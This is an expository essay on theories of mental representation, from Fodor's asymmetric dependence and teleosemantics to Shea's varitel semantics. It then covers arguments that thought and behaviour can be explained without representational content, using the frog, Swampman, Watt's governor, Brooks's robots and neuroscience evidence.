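The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science remarks that no one has ever endorsed a theory this crude, but its failure is instructive. One dark night the farmer sees a horse across a field, X occurs, and she takes the horse for a cow. Horses on dark nights are now among the causes of X. So according to the theory, X represents *cow or horse on a dark night*, and since the animal is a horse on a dark night, the farmer has made no mistake. The theory rules out any other error in the same way, because whatever causes X is part of what X represents. Fodor made this famous in 1984 as the *disjunction problem*, a disjunction being a statement of the form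 "A or B."

It doesn't help to say that a state represents whatever *reliably* causes it. Suppose X has occurred a hundred times, 90 times because of a cow, 8 times because of a horse on a dark night, and twice for other reasons. Then

P(cow | X) = 0.90

P(cow or horse on a dark night | X) = 0.98

A disjunction is always at least as probable as any of its parts, so a theory that defines content as the most reliable cause will always select a longer list of causes. Shea adds that the strongest correlates of a brain state are usually other brain states. An animal may also depend on a weak correlation. For example, it may be worth heeding a rustle that only slightly raises the probability of a predator, if ignoring it could be fatal.

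Dennis Stampe suggested in 1977 that only causes operating under the right conditions should count. The rings in a stump show a tree's age if the weather was normal while the tree grew, but a severe drought can leave a year without a ring. Similarly, X might represent whatever causes it in good light and at a reasonable distance. That excludes the horse, but it doesn't exclude the image on the farmer's retina, which also causes X in good light, or a carton of milk that makes her think of a cow. A theorist could define the right conditions as those in which only cows cause X, but that choice would make sense only if X already meant *cow*.

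### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor noticed a difference between cows and horses that the simple theory ignores. Horses on dark nights cause X only because cows do, since the farmer mistakes them for cows, but cows would cause X even if there were no horses. He made this difference the basis of his own theory. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, X means *cow* if:

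1. It is a law that cows cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, its doing so depends on cows' causing X, but cows' causing X does not depend on it.
3. The dependence holds at a single time, and does not consist in one connection's having led to the other.

To apply the theory, we imagine removing one connection and ask whether the other would remain. If cows stopped causing X in the farmer, horses on dark nights would stop causing it too. If she bought a better flashlight, horses would stop causing X, but cows would still cause it. So X means *cow*, and she was mistaken when she applied it to a horse.

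The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell because they already salivated at food. Without it, the theory might imply that salivation means *food*.

One objection is that a surgeon could produce X with an electrode, whether or not cows cause it. Electrodes could produce almost any brain state, so hardly any would meet the second condition. Even if Fodor excluded causes that bypass the senses, he would still have trouble with the image on the retina. Suppose for simplicity that cows always produce the same image. If that image stopped causing X, cows would stop causing X too. But if someone dyed every cow green, cows would no longer produce the image and so would no longer cause X, while the image still could. The connection between cows and X therefore depends on the connection between the image and X, but not vice versa. So by Fodor's conditions,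 X means the image on the retina.

Real cows produce many different images, as well as sounds and smells. Breaking the connection between X and one of these would leave the others in place, so there may be no single connection on which all the rest depend. In that case the theory assigns X no content. This seems the most damaging objection, because everything we perceive reaches us through intermediaries like these.

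Critics also ask why the dependence between horses and cows should hold. The obvious answer, that the farmer takes the horse to be a cow, assumes the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain.

### What the frog sees

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function. Many philosophers of biology explain this by history. People have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise did nothing to help those ancestors survive. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. *Teleosemantics* explains error in a similar way. On this approach, a state's content depends on a function that the state, or whatever uses it, acquired through selection or learning.

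Dretske held that a state represents a condition if it has the function of indicating that condition. Indicating a condition means carrying information about it, in his strict sense. So the farmer's state X might have acquired the function of indicating cows when she was a child, and on the dark night it fails to perform that function.

Fodor objected that a horse on a dark night would also have caused X during her childhood lessons, if one had come by, so the lessons don't settle whether she learned to recognize only cows or also horses on dark nights. Saying that her teacher had cows in mind explains the content of her state by the content of the teacher's. Dretske's later theory has a better answer. If an animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light has indicated a peanut there, then the peanut explains why the animal still reaches that way, and the state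 it acquired by learning is about the peanut.

Dretske worried about the problem posed by ocean bacteria that can't survive in water with much oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets, which pull them toward magnetic north and so down into the mud, where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets are working properly. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a state has a definite content only in a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, but he later dropped this requirement.

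Ruth Millikan argues that a representation's content depends on what its users need from it. A honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance that guides other bees to nectar. Two seconds of vertical waggling might correspond to nectar 400 meters away in the direction of the sun. In the past, bees that responded to this dance by flying 400 meters toward the sun helped their hive only when there was nectar there, so for Millikan the dance means that there is nectar there. More generally, she holds that natural selection preserved the users of a representation because their past responses to it succeeded, and that its content is the condition those successes required.

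Philosophers have argued most about the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly but might be a pellet from a BB gun. As Bergman points out, the state that makes the frog snap does not seem to represent pellets, even if pellets reliably cause it. On Millikan's theory, the state represents food, because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so a frog that swallows a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

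Karen Neander disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, she argued that a frog's visual system can't respond to whether something is nutritious, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. In her view, evolution selected it for responding to things that are small, dark and moving, and this is what the frog's state represents. So the frog represents a pellet accurately. It would misrepresent an experimenter's hand if brain damage made it snap at the hand, as some injured frogs do.

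Neander also argues that the frog's visual system represents small moving things, not the patterns of light on its retina. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the things, and not the other way around. On her account, the content is whatever the system responds to by way of the light.

Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle such disputes. If the flies in a pond are the only small, dark, moving things there, then snapping at flies and snapping at small dark things are equally useful for a frog. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that a heart's pumping and thumping also go together, yet only pumping helped hearts spread. That is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't tell us which content the frog's state has. Detecting something small and dark and swallowing something nutritious both helped frogs survive, and they did the second by doing the first. Evolution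 often works through such chains. A gene might spread among antelopes because it alters their hemoglobin, so that they take up more oxygen, can graze on higher ground, and eat better. We need some further principle to say which link is the function of the gene, or the content of a state, and Millikan and Neander offer different ones.

Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show that Millikan had chosen the wrong principle. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that occurs when they see something red. These kimu enjoy the state and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*. But a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf,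 and it would eagerly walk toward a red flag planted in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this consequence. Neander's theory implies that the state represents red, which is much easier to believe.

The frog with the pellet is harder for Neander, because we would like to explain its wasted effort by an error, and on her theory it made none. Perhaps the two theories serve different purposes. A scientist studying how the frog's brain picks out targets needs to know which visible features it responds to, while one explaining why the frog starves despite catching pellets needs to mention food. David Papineau thinks that the content of such a simple creature's states is indeterminate. We can accept this about frogs but not about people, because a traveler's belief about a bridge is determinately about the bridge rather than the words on her phone.

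Teleosemantics also has trouble explaining how we represent things that couldn't have made the right kind of difference to our ancestors' survival. Quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor could have benefited from responding differently to their presence and absence. Some defenders say people build concepts such as "quark" out of simpler ones, but nobody has explained in detail how.

### Maps that match too much

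The theories considered so far deal with one state at a time, but a rat's map has many parts, and the relations among them seem to matter. In a *structural representation*, relations among the vehicles stand for relations among the things represented. Suppose a way of pairing each vehicle *a* with a thing *f(a)*. The two structures match if, for any vehicles *a* and *b*,

*a* is related to *b* if and only if *f(a)* is related to *f(b)*.

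The two relations can be of different kinds. For example, a corridor might have a door at one end, a window halfway along and food at the other end, with a cell in a rat's brain corresponding to each. The door and window cells tend to fire together, as do the window and food cells, but the door and food cells do not. Firing together, as a relation between cells, then matches being next to each other, as a relation between places. A rat at the door could use these cells to work out that the way to the food leads past the window.

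Paul Churchland has suggested that people represent faces that look more alike with more similar states. If the same is true of animals, a farmer's state for cows is more like her state for horses than her state for hens. On this view, the state represents cows because of its position in this pattern of similarities, so if a horse on a dark night puts her in that state, she has made a mistake.

Matching structures are far too easy to find. The three cells match the corridor equally well if we pair the door cell with the food and the food cell with the door. They also match Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or three people standing in line. If any relation will do, any three objects match the corridor. We can assign each of three pebbles to a place and call two pebbles "related" when their places are next to each other. Stampe raised a similar problem about pictures. A photograph of Judy looks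 just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera.

Causes can also help fix what a rat's place cells represent, since the cell for the door fires when the rat is at the door. Shea adds that the relation between the cells represents something only if the rat uses that relation. When a rat rests or is about to set off, its place cells sometimes fire in sequences that correspond to routes. If its brain chooses the shorter route by how quickly one cell activates the next, it is using the connections between the cells as a guide to distance, and those connections represent distance.

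The philosopher Elisabeth Camp points out that a rat's brain could also store a list of pairs of places the rat has traveled between, somewhat like a list of short sentences. Shea agrees that such a list would not be a structural representation, even if the brain had compiled it by detecting which cells fired together. He also concedes that the evidence that rats navigate by these sequences is not yet conclusive.

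*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes the related point that even if two artificial neural networks treat the same inputs as similar, this match doesn't settle what the states of either one represent. Landau and Keren are replying to some researchers who found that networks become more alike in this way as they grow, and who concluded that the networks are converging on the structure of reality.

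### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and seems to talk philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors, has never learned anything, and has never met the people he greets.

On Fodor's theory, Swampman can think about cows from the first moment, because the content of his states depends only on what would cause them now, not on how he came to have them. A theory based on structure alone gives the same result, since his brain has exactly the same structure as Davidson's. According to teleosemantics, he has no thoughts, because nothing in him has been through selection or learning, and so nothing in him has a function. Davidson also denied that Swampman had thoughts, but his reasons concerned a person's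 history, not functions.

Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts. Dretske tried to weaken their intuition with a story about a storm in a junkyard that throws together a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The copy is perfect except that the needle on its "gas gauge" doesn't move when the amount of gas changes. Nobody designed this gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. Millikan and Neander argue that intuitions about Swampman don't matter much. In 1700 people would have called any liquid that looked and tasted like water "water," but they would have been wrong if it was not H₂O. Likewise, Swampman might seem to have thoughts without having any.

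That defense is fair as long as teleosemantics gives the best account of real creatures. It is less convincing about consciousness. If Swampman has the same sensation Davidson had when looking at a tomato, presumably it seems to Swampman that something is red, and this already looks like a state with content. Dretske was willing to deny that Swampman is conscious.

Shea makes an objection that doesn't depend on intuitions about the first moment. Suppose Swampman spends a month in the house and learns where the coffee is. He can then find it in the dark, and we would naturally explain this by saying he remembers where it is. A theory that bases content on evolution alone rules out this explanation, however long he lives. But if an inner map explains how a rat finds food in a room it has learned, it is hard to see why the rat's distant ancestors should matter.

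### Shea's account

Shea wants a theory on which representations explain success and failure, as the accuracy of a rat's map explains whether the rat finds its way. Shea therefore has to define success without mentioning content. Shea restricts the theory to states like those that guide a rat's route or a person's arm, and sets aside beliefs, desires and anything conscious, so the theory does not explain why a traveler's belief is about a bridge.

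He defines success in terms of *task functions*. Producing an outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is *robust*, meaning that the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances.
- Either the outcome is *stabilized*, meaning that producing it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now, or someone designed the system to produce it.

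An outcome can become stabilized through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or by helping to keep an individual organism alive. All three apply to a mountain chickadee that returns to food it has hidden. It can find the food from many starting points, and doing so has fed it, rewarded it, and helped its ancestors reproduce. People's ability to reach for things is also robust. People wearing goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss a target at first, but after some practice they can touch it again. A ball that constantly shakes itself will end up at the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere inside it, but this is not a robust outcome in Shea's sense because the ball does the same thing whatever its circumstances.

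A system may perform its task functions using internal components that are related to its surroundings. Shea considers two such *exploitable relations*, correlation and structural correspondence. A component represents a condition if its correlation or correspondence with that condition directly explains how the system performs a task function. Combining the two kinds of relation with four sources of task function gives eight sets of conditions, each sufficient for a state to have content. Shea calls the theory *varitel semantics* and does not claim that it covers every kind of representation.

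He illustrates it with a machine that moves along a line. Suppose there is a charger 10 meters from the start. The machine has a register, *r*, that varies with its distance from the start, and a stored number, *t*. It subtracts one from the other,

*δ* = *t* − *r*,

and drives forward at a speed that depends on *δ*, or backward if *δ* is negative. At first *t* changes at random, so the machine stops in all sorts of places. When it happens to stop at the charger, *t* stays fixed at 10. From then on, if the machine is 4 meters from the start, *δ* is 6 and it drives forward. If someone pushes it to 12 meters, *δ* is −2 and it backs up. Reaching the charger is now robust, and the machine does it because of what happened when it did so before.

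The register correlates with the machine's distance from the start, but also with a voltage in its sensor. The voltage helps the machine reach the charger only because it varies with the distance, so *r* represents the distance. Suppose a fault makes *r* read 2 meters too high. The machine stops at 8 meters, where *r* reads 10, and its battery runs down. The misrepresentation explains both why the machine failed and where it stopped. We can't get rid of the error by saying that *r* represents "the distance, or 2 meters less than the reading when there is a fault," because the faulty readings never helped the machine recharge. Similar reasoning suggests that the frog's state represents food, since its correlation with food explains how snapping keeps the frog alive.

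Shea's version of Swampman is a copy of this machine that an earthquake throws together in an engineer's workshop. The copy also runs to the charger. If a jolt then changes *t* and the copy runs somewhere else, Shea thinks there is at first no answer to whether it has made a mistake or just has a new destination. But once the copy has recharged a few times, its history makes the charger its proper destination, and stopping elsewhere is a failure. Swampman's internal states likewise have no content when he first appears, but they acquire some as he learns and as his behavior keeps him alive.

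This is much more plausible than denying him content forever, but it has an odd consequence. If Swampman reaches for a cup on his first morning and grasps it, the same processes guide his arm as on the hundredth morning. On Shea's view, only the later reach is a success that a representation could explain. He accepts this, arguing that nothing yet distinguishes success from failure on the first morning. That argument will not persuade someone who thinks getting the cup is already a success.

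Shea's conditions also depend heavily on the word "directly." When a macaque picks up a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help explain why it keeps behaving this way, but Shea counts only getting the grape as a direct contribution. This restriction is reasonable, but he is using it to choose one link in a chain of causes, as Millikan and Neander had to do with the frog.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer thinks Shea's theory is too permissive. He would reserve representation for systems that can use an inner model of something when it isn't present, whereas Shea's conditions cover much simpler systems. Shea replied that representation can exist where we don't need it to explain anything. Similarly, we can explain why dark moths outnumber pale ones in a forest of dark trees by saying that birds eat the pale ones, without mentioning natural selection, even though it is at work.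 The reply is sound, but it means that showing that a system has representations doesn't show that they explain much of what it does.

Whether a trained machine could have content depends partly on where its functions come from. Shea admits that a designed function depends on the designer's intentions, so it can't explain how content arises in the first place. But learning from feedback can provide functions without relying on anyone's intentions, which is why Landau and Keren think artificial systems could have representations without an evolutionary history. A theory based on natural selection alone would rule out content in these systems, but one based on structure alone would attribute content to almost anything.

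| Theory | Can a state be wrong? | Does content need a history? | Could a trained machine qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | No | No | Yes, as could almost anything |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | Yes, if its cause depends on another cause in the right way | No | Yes, if its states meet the same conditions |
| Dretske's teleosemantics | Yes, if it fails to indicate what it should | Yes, of selection or learning | Yes, through learning |
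| Millikan's teleosemantics | Yes, if the condition its users need does not hold | Yes, usually of natural selection | Only if training counts as a suitable kind of selection |
| Structural match alone | Only if something else settles what it should match | No | Yes, but so could three pebbles |
| Shea's varitel semantics | Yes, and the error can explain a failure | Yes, but recent learning is enough | Yes, through feedback or, derivatively, design |

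## Explaining thought and behavior without representational content

Shea accepted that a system can contain representations that we don't need to mention to explain what it does. Other philosophers go further and argue that if causes alone explain a system's behavior, we have no reason to say that it represents anything. Some object only to calling certain brain cells representations, while others deny that any creature without language has states with content.

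### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asks what a physical state has to do to function as a representation. He calls this the *job description challenge*, and he thinks philosophers neglected it because they were busy asking what gives representations their content. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, quotes Ramsey's requirement that a state's content be "in some way pertinent to how it is used." We can apply the challenge by explaining a system's behavior twice, first describing the state only as a cause and then adding what it represents. The state fails the challenge if the second explanation explains nothing more than the first.

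An old household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm. When the room cools, the strip bends until it touches an electrical contact, and the furnace starts. When the room warms up, the strip bends back and the furnace stops. It doesn't help us predict anything to add that the strip represents the temperature, on the grounds that the manufacturer installed it because its shape varies with the temperature. If the strip warps and the furnace runs all night, it is enough to say that the strip now touches the contact at 25 degrees instead of 18.

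Ramsey makes the same point about the firing pin of a gun. *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011) explains that the pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and that gunmakers put it there for that reason. The pin therefore meets Dretske's conditions for representing the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents anything. Ramsey uses the word *receptor* for a state that some condition reliably activates. He argues that the brain cells that respond to edges are receptors, and that neuroscientists who say these cells represent edges are describing relays.

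Maps have a stronger claim to explain behavior by representing something. Ramsey imagines two driverless cars on a track with an S-shaped bend. The first has rods sticking out of its sides, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the rod turns the wheels away from that wall. The second has a groove inside it with the same shape as the bend. As the car advances, a rudder slides along the groove and turns the front wheels to match. Contact with the walls steers the first car. The track has no effect on the second car's steering, so to explain why its turns suit the track, we have to mention that the groove matches the bend. If workers moved the bend ten meters farther on, the second car would turn ten meters too early.

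Ramsey thinks that the older computer models of the mind contain inner maps of this kind, but that most theories in neuroscience and most neural network models contain only receptors. *Representation Reconsidered* compares the situation to astronomy after Copernicus. Astronomers had believed that solid spheres carried the stars around the earth each night. Copernicus explained the motion by the earth's rotation, so the spheres were no longer needed to explain it, but he kept them anyway.

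Sprevak replies that neuroscientists also explain success by inner models, and that a receptor can be part of one. When a woman reaches for the edge of a table, the activity of her edge cells stands in for the edge while other parts of her brain determine where to move her hand. Morgan (2013) doubts that receptors and maps really differ. The column of a thermometer, for example, responds to the temperature as a receptor does, but the order of its heights also matches the order of temperatures, as on a one-dimensional map.

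So Ramsey's test is reasonable, but whether a brain cell passes it depends on what the rest of the brain does with the cell's activity, which we can't learn by classifying the cell as a receptor. Ward extends the test to states that direct behavior. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen without commanding the blood to do so. Ward holds that a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviors. A traveler's intention to reach a town qualifies, because it can lead her to look for a ferry if she finds the bridge closed.

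### A steam engine and a robot that collected cans

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder asked whether a mind might work without any inner stand-ins, and used a steam engine to show what he meant. Engines in eighteenth-century mills had to run at a constant speed, although the steam pressure varied and workers kept connecting and disconnecting machines. A modern engineer might write a program for the valve that lets in the steam:

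1. Measure the engine's speed.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve, and start again.

This program needs symbols for the speed, the pressure and the valve's position. James Watt solved the problem in 1788 without any. He had the engine turn an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a heavy ball. The faster the spindle turns, the farther the arms swing out and up. Watt connected the arms to the valve so that it narrows as they rise. When workers disconnect a loom, the engine speeds up and the arms rise, which lets in less steam. The engine then slows, the arms drop, and the valve widens again.

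Let *θ* be the angle between an arm and the spindle, *l* the arm's length, *ω* the engine's speed, *n* the number of times the spindle turns for each turn of the engine, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* the friction at the hinge. Van Gelder described the arms by the equation

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*.

The first term on the right comes from the spinning, which throws the arms outward. The second comes from gravity, which pulls them down, and the third from friction. When the arms hold steady, cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). Arms half a meter long settle at about 52 degrees when the spindle turns 54 times a minute, 60 degrees at 60 turns, and 66 degrees at 66 turns. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and therefore on *θ*. The arm angle and the engine's speed continually change each other, so the governor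 has no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed, partly because the arms take time to respond to a change, so the two correspond only when the engine is running steadily. That is a poor reason, because a fuel gauge also lags behind the tank but still represents the fuel level. William Bechtel replied that the angle does stand in for the speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve's linkage responds to it. But the same is true of the thermostat's strip, and the two equations explain everything the governor does. By Ramsey's test, van Gelder was right about the governor, though this does not settle whether minds resemble it.

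The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who worked at MIT, built robots to test whether behavior requires internal representations. In the 1980s most mobile robots built a detailed inner model of a room, planned a path through the model, and then moved, often very slowly. Brooks preferred to "use the world as its own model." He gave his robots layers of simple behaviors, each connecting sensors to motors. In the robot Allen, the lowest layer made it move away from obstacles, the second made it wander in a new direction about every ten seconds, and the third sent it toward distant places it detected.

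Herbert, a later robot from the same laboratory, collected empty soda cans from people's offices. One set of behaviors drove Herbert up to anything shaped like a can and then stopped the wheels. The arm started to reach whenever the wheels had stopped turning, without receiving any message that a can was there. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert had no plan for picking up a can and no record of where the cans were.

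These robots showed that a machine can find its way around a real office with far less inner modeling than most engineers had assumed it needed. But Herbert could respond only to what was in front of it. Maja Matarić, in Brooks's group, wanted a robot that could return to a chosen place, so she built Toto, which stored the landmarks it passed and the connections between them. These records formed a map, even though Toto stored them in the same kind of simple units that controlled its other behavior.

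People constantly deal with things that are absent. Someone sitting in a hotel can work out how many windows her house has by imagining each room and counting. Nothing in the hotel varies with the number of windows in her house, so she can't use the world as its own model. If she answers 13 when there are 14, she probably left out the pantry. To explain why she is off by exactly one, we have to compare what she imagined with the house. A defender of van Gelder could correctly say that living in the house changed her brain, and that her brain now causes her to say "13," but that doesn't explain the size of her error.

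This is good evidence that people have inner states that represent the world, but it doesn't show that they use such states to walk or to catch a ball. Krakauer holds that imagining Narnia requires representation but most intelligent behavior does not, since an arctic fox survives without wondering what ice is. The fox may be a bad example, because a fox that returns to buried food faces a version of the hotel guest's problem.

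### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that the trouble lies deeper than the question of which behavior needs representations. In *Radicalizing Enactivism*, they argue that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's can't explain how a creature without language could have states with content. They call this the *hard problem of content*. Their argument comes to roughly this:

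1. A state has content only if there is a condition under which it would be accurate.
2. One thing carries information about another if the two reliably vary together.
3. Varying together does not give either of them a condition under which it would be accurate.
4. Apart from language and the practices that come with it, nature supplies only this kind of information.
5. So creatures without language have no states with content.

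The third premise seems right. When a drought leaves a tree one ring short, a forester who counts the rings to find its age makes a mistake, but the tree does not. Hutto and Myin accept that people who share a language have beliefs that are true or false. They deny that frogs and dogs have such beliefs, and that human perception involves content at its most basic level.

Supporters of teleosemantics accept the first three premises. Dretske himself held that information can't be false. They reject the fourth, because selection and learning also supply functions, and a state with a function can fail to perform it. In *Representation and mental representation*, Rupert (2018) defends a view of this kind using Dretske's distinction between two sorts of cause. Suppose that whenever a certain state occurs in a farmer's brain, she fetches her milking stool. The state's electrical properties are the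 *triggering cause* of her movement. Her brain connects that state to fetching a stool rather than a saddle because the state occurred in the past when there was a cow, and fetching a stool then got her some milk. Dretske called this a *structuring cause*. On Dretske's account, the state's content matters because the state's relation to cows explains how her brain came to have this connection.

Hutto and Myin answer that a state's function determines what the state is supposed to respond to, but doesn't make the state right or wrong about anything. A kidney that stops filtering blood has failed, but it isn't inaccurate. Unlike that kidney, a frog that snaps at a pellet is working properly, but this doesn't show that the frog has misrepresented the pellet. A healthy sperm cell that never reaches an egg also fails to do what sperm are for without making a mistake.

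A better answer appeals to how the failure depends on the state. The farther off the register in Shea's machine is, the farther from its charger the machine stops. We can compare each reading with a distance, and the difference explains where the machine ends up. There is no comparable quantity that a failing kidney gets wrong. This reply works well for a rat's map, which can be wrong in many ways. It works less well for the frog, whose state is either present or absent, so Hutto and Myin's view is easier to accept for the frog than for the rat.

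Rupert also objects to their method. They assert, against Dretske, that "Bits of the world do not indicate other bits of the world." Rupert replies that a scientist may define a technical term like "indicate" however she likes, as long as the definition helps explain intelligent behavior. This is a fair point about the word, but a definition can't show that the states it picks out have accuracy conditions.

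The fourth premise raises a further difficulty for Hutto and Myin. The first people to use language had ancestors who did not. If those ancestors had no states with content, then creatures without content developed practices that produced it. Hutto and Myin accept this. But it means that some natural processes can give rise to accuracy conditions, so Hutto and Myin need to explain why only social ones can.

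### Evidence from brains

Neuroscientists report that they have found representations of faces, numbers and places. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, tried to say what evidence supports such reports. They use the example of an experimenter who shows people apples and looks for brain activity that represents ripeness. Let *s* be whether the apple is ripe, *r* the response of some group of brain cells, and *n* another feature, such as color. *H*(*s*) is the uncertainty about *s*, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. *I*(*s*; *r*) is the amount by which learning *r* reduces the uncertainty about *s*. A vertical bar means "given," so *H*(*r* | *s*) is the uncertainty about *r* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *s*. The first three of their four tests are:

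- sensitivity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*)
- specificity = *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*)
- invariance = 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*)

Suppose half the apples are ripe, and half of the ripe ones and half of the unripe ones are red, while the rest are green. The cells' response is 4 for ripe red apples, 3 for ripe green ones, 2 for unripe red ones and 1 for unripe green ones. A response of 3 or 4 always means that the apple is ripe, so the sensitivity is 1. Ripeness accounts for only one of the two bits of uncertainty about the response, so the specificity is 1/2. Color accounts for the other bit, so the invariance is 0. The cells respond to both ripeness and color, and an experimenter who used only red apples would have missed the effect of color.

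The fourth test is whether the brain uses the information, which Pohl and colleagues call *functionality*. Experimenters can test this by changing brain activity directly. In 1990 Daniel Salzman and two colleagues trained monkeys to watch a cloud of moving dots and report its direction by looking toward one of two lights. Each cell in a brain area called MT responds most strongly to motion in a particular direction. On some trials, the experimenters passed a weak current through a cluster of MT cells that prefer the same direction. The monkeys then reported the cells' preferred direction more often, although the dots had not changed. Other researchers found that chemical damage to MT specifically impairs monkeys' perception of motion.

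According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey reply that non-representational "causal mediators" explain such data equally well. On that account, moving dots excite the MT cells, which help to cause an eye movement, and a current has the same effect because it excites the same cells. Krakauer and Ramsey do not reject all representation. Krakauer said in Middlebrooks (2025), *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?*, that a week on a neurology ward would remove anyone's doubts about *mental* representations. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint critical of Pohl and colleagues, likewise accepts representations at higher levels of analysis but finds no compelling evidence that neurons have this role.

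The firing pin shows that passing the four tests isn't enough to make something a representation. The pin's position is perfectly sensitive and specific to whether someone has pulled the trigger. It doesn't depend on who pulled the trigger or what color the gun is, and it causes the shot. If the pin passes all four tests without representing anything, a brain cell could too. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, had already argued that evidence that a state correlates with something and causes behavior is not enough to show that it represents anything.

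In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, the version they published two years later, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) state that they are describing how neuroscientists study representations, not what a representation is. They present the tests as four "dimensions" along which researchers can compare their findings. This makes the framework easier to defend but leaves Krakauer and Ramsey's question open.

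Neuroscientists may not have a settled view of what it means for brain activity to represent something. For *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences* (2023), Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed about 800 researchers, using descriptions of experiments in which a brain area responds to a stimulus such as a face. The researchers hesitated over whether the activity represents the face or is about it. They were also very reluctant to say that the brain *misrepresents* anything, even when an area that usually responds to faces responds to a house. Favela and Machery conclude that neuroscientists don't distinguish representations, which can be wrong, from signs that can't be, such as smoke as a sign of fire. If they are right, many neuroscientists who report "representations" in the brain are claiming much less than the word suggests.

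Some experiments are harder to explain by relays. Pohl and colleagues describe one on a rodent's place cells. While the animal slept, the experimenters stimulated a reward pathway in its brain when a chosen place cell fired spontaneously. Once awake and back in the enclosure, the animal headed for the spot where that cell normally fires. The spot could not have caused the cell to fire during sleep. The cell also could not have guided the animal there just by firing at the spot, because the animal had to reach the spot first. Something in the animal's brain must have connected the cell with a place where the animal was not, and with a way of getting there.

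Krakauer and Ramsey say that evidence that a neural state is a representation should depend on how higher-level operations "consume" that state. The sleep experiment is evidence of that kind, though it gives stronger support to the claim that the animal has a map than to the claim that any one cell represents a place. It also doesn't reveal the map's structure. Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that the map-like structures many philosophers expect do not show up in recordings of neurons. Kenneth Aizawa thinks that this debate relies too much on correlations. As Sprevak and Fallon report, he points out that scientists often infer unobserved states because those states would explain behavior, which is how Tolman arrived at the rat's map before anyone had recorded from a place cell.

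### Egan on vehicles and glosses

Frances Egan agrees with the critics that causes explain thought and behavior, but she sees no reason for scientists to stop talking about representation. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that representational vehicles, the internal states said to carry content, are real, while their content is a *gloss*, an informal description that theorists add because it is useful. The same kind of state might have had different content, or none.

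Suppose a mechanism in the eye receives the brightness at six neighboring points, 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, and subtracts each number from the next. Its output is 0, 0, 40, 0, 0. Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* says this kind of description gives the states *mathematical content*, since they stand for the calculation's inputs and outputs. Egan sees little point in asking whether the states *really* represent those numbers. The description is justified if it captures which physical states lead to which others.

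The output of 40 marks a sudden change in brightness. In our surroundings such changes usually occur at the edges of objects, so the mechanism helps the animal find edges. Egan treats this as an ordinary fact about the animal's environment that can be stated without mentioning content. A scientist may still find it convenient to say that the 40 represents an edge. She can then call it an error when the border of a shadow produces the same output, and connect the calculation with the ability she set out to explain, seeing where things are. According to *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024), calling a cell a representation of an edge also lets researchers justify ignoring the events in the retina and optic nerve that affect its response to an edge.

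Egan's view makes the dispute about the frog much less puzzling. Scientists with different purposes can say the frog's state represents flies, food, or small, dark, moving things, and Egan thinks there is no further fact about which description is correct.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that our inability to say exactly what the frog's state represents doesn't show that it represents nothing, or that its content depends on our interests. Orlandi also thinks Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. A barometer's mechanism can serve as an altimeter in one device and a tire gauge in another, but someone who thinks function determines content will deny that states with such different functions are the same kind of representation.

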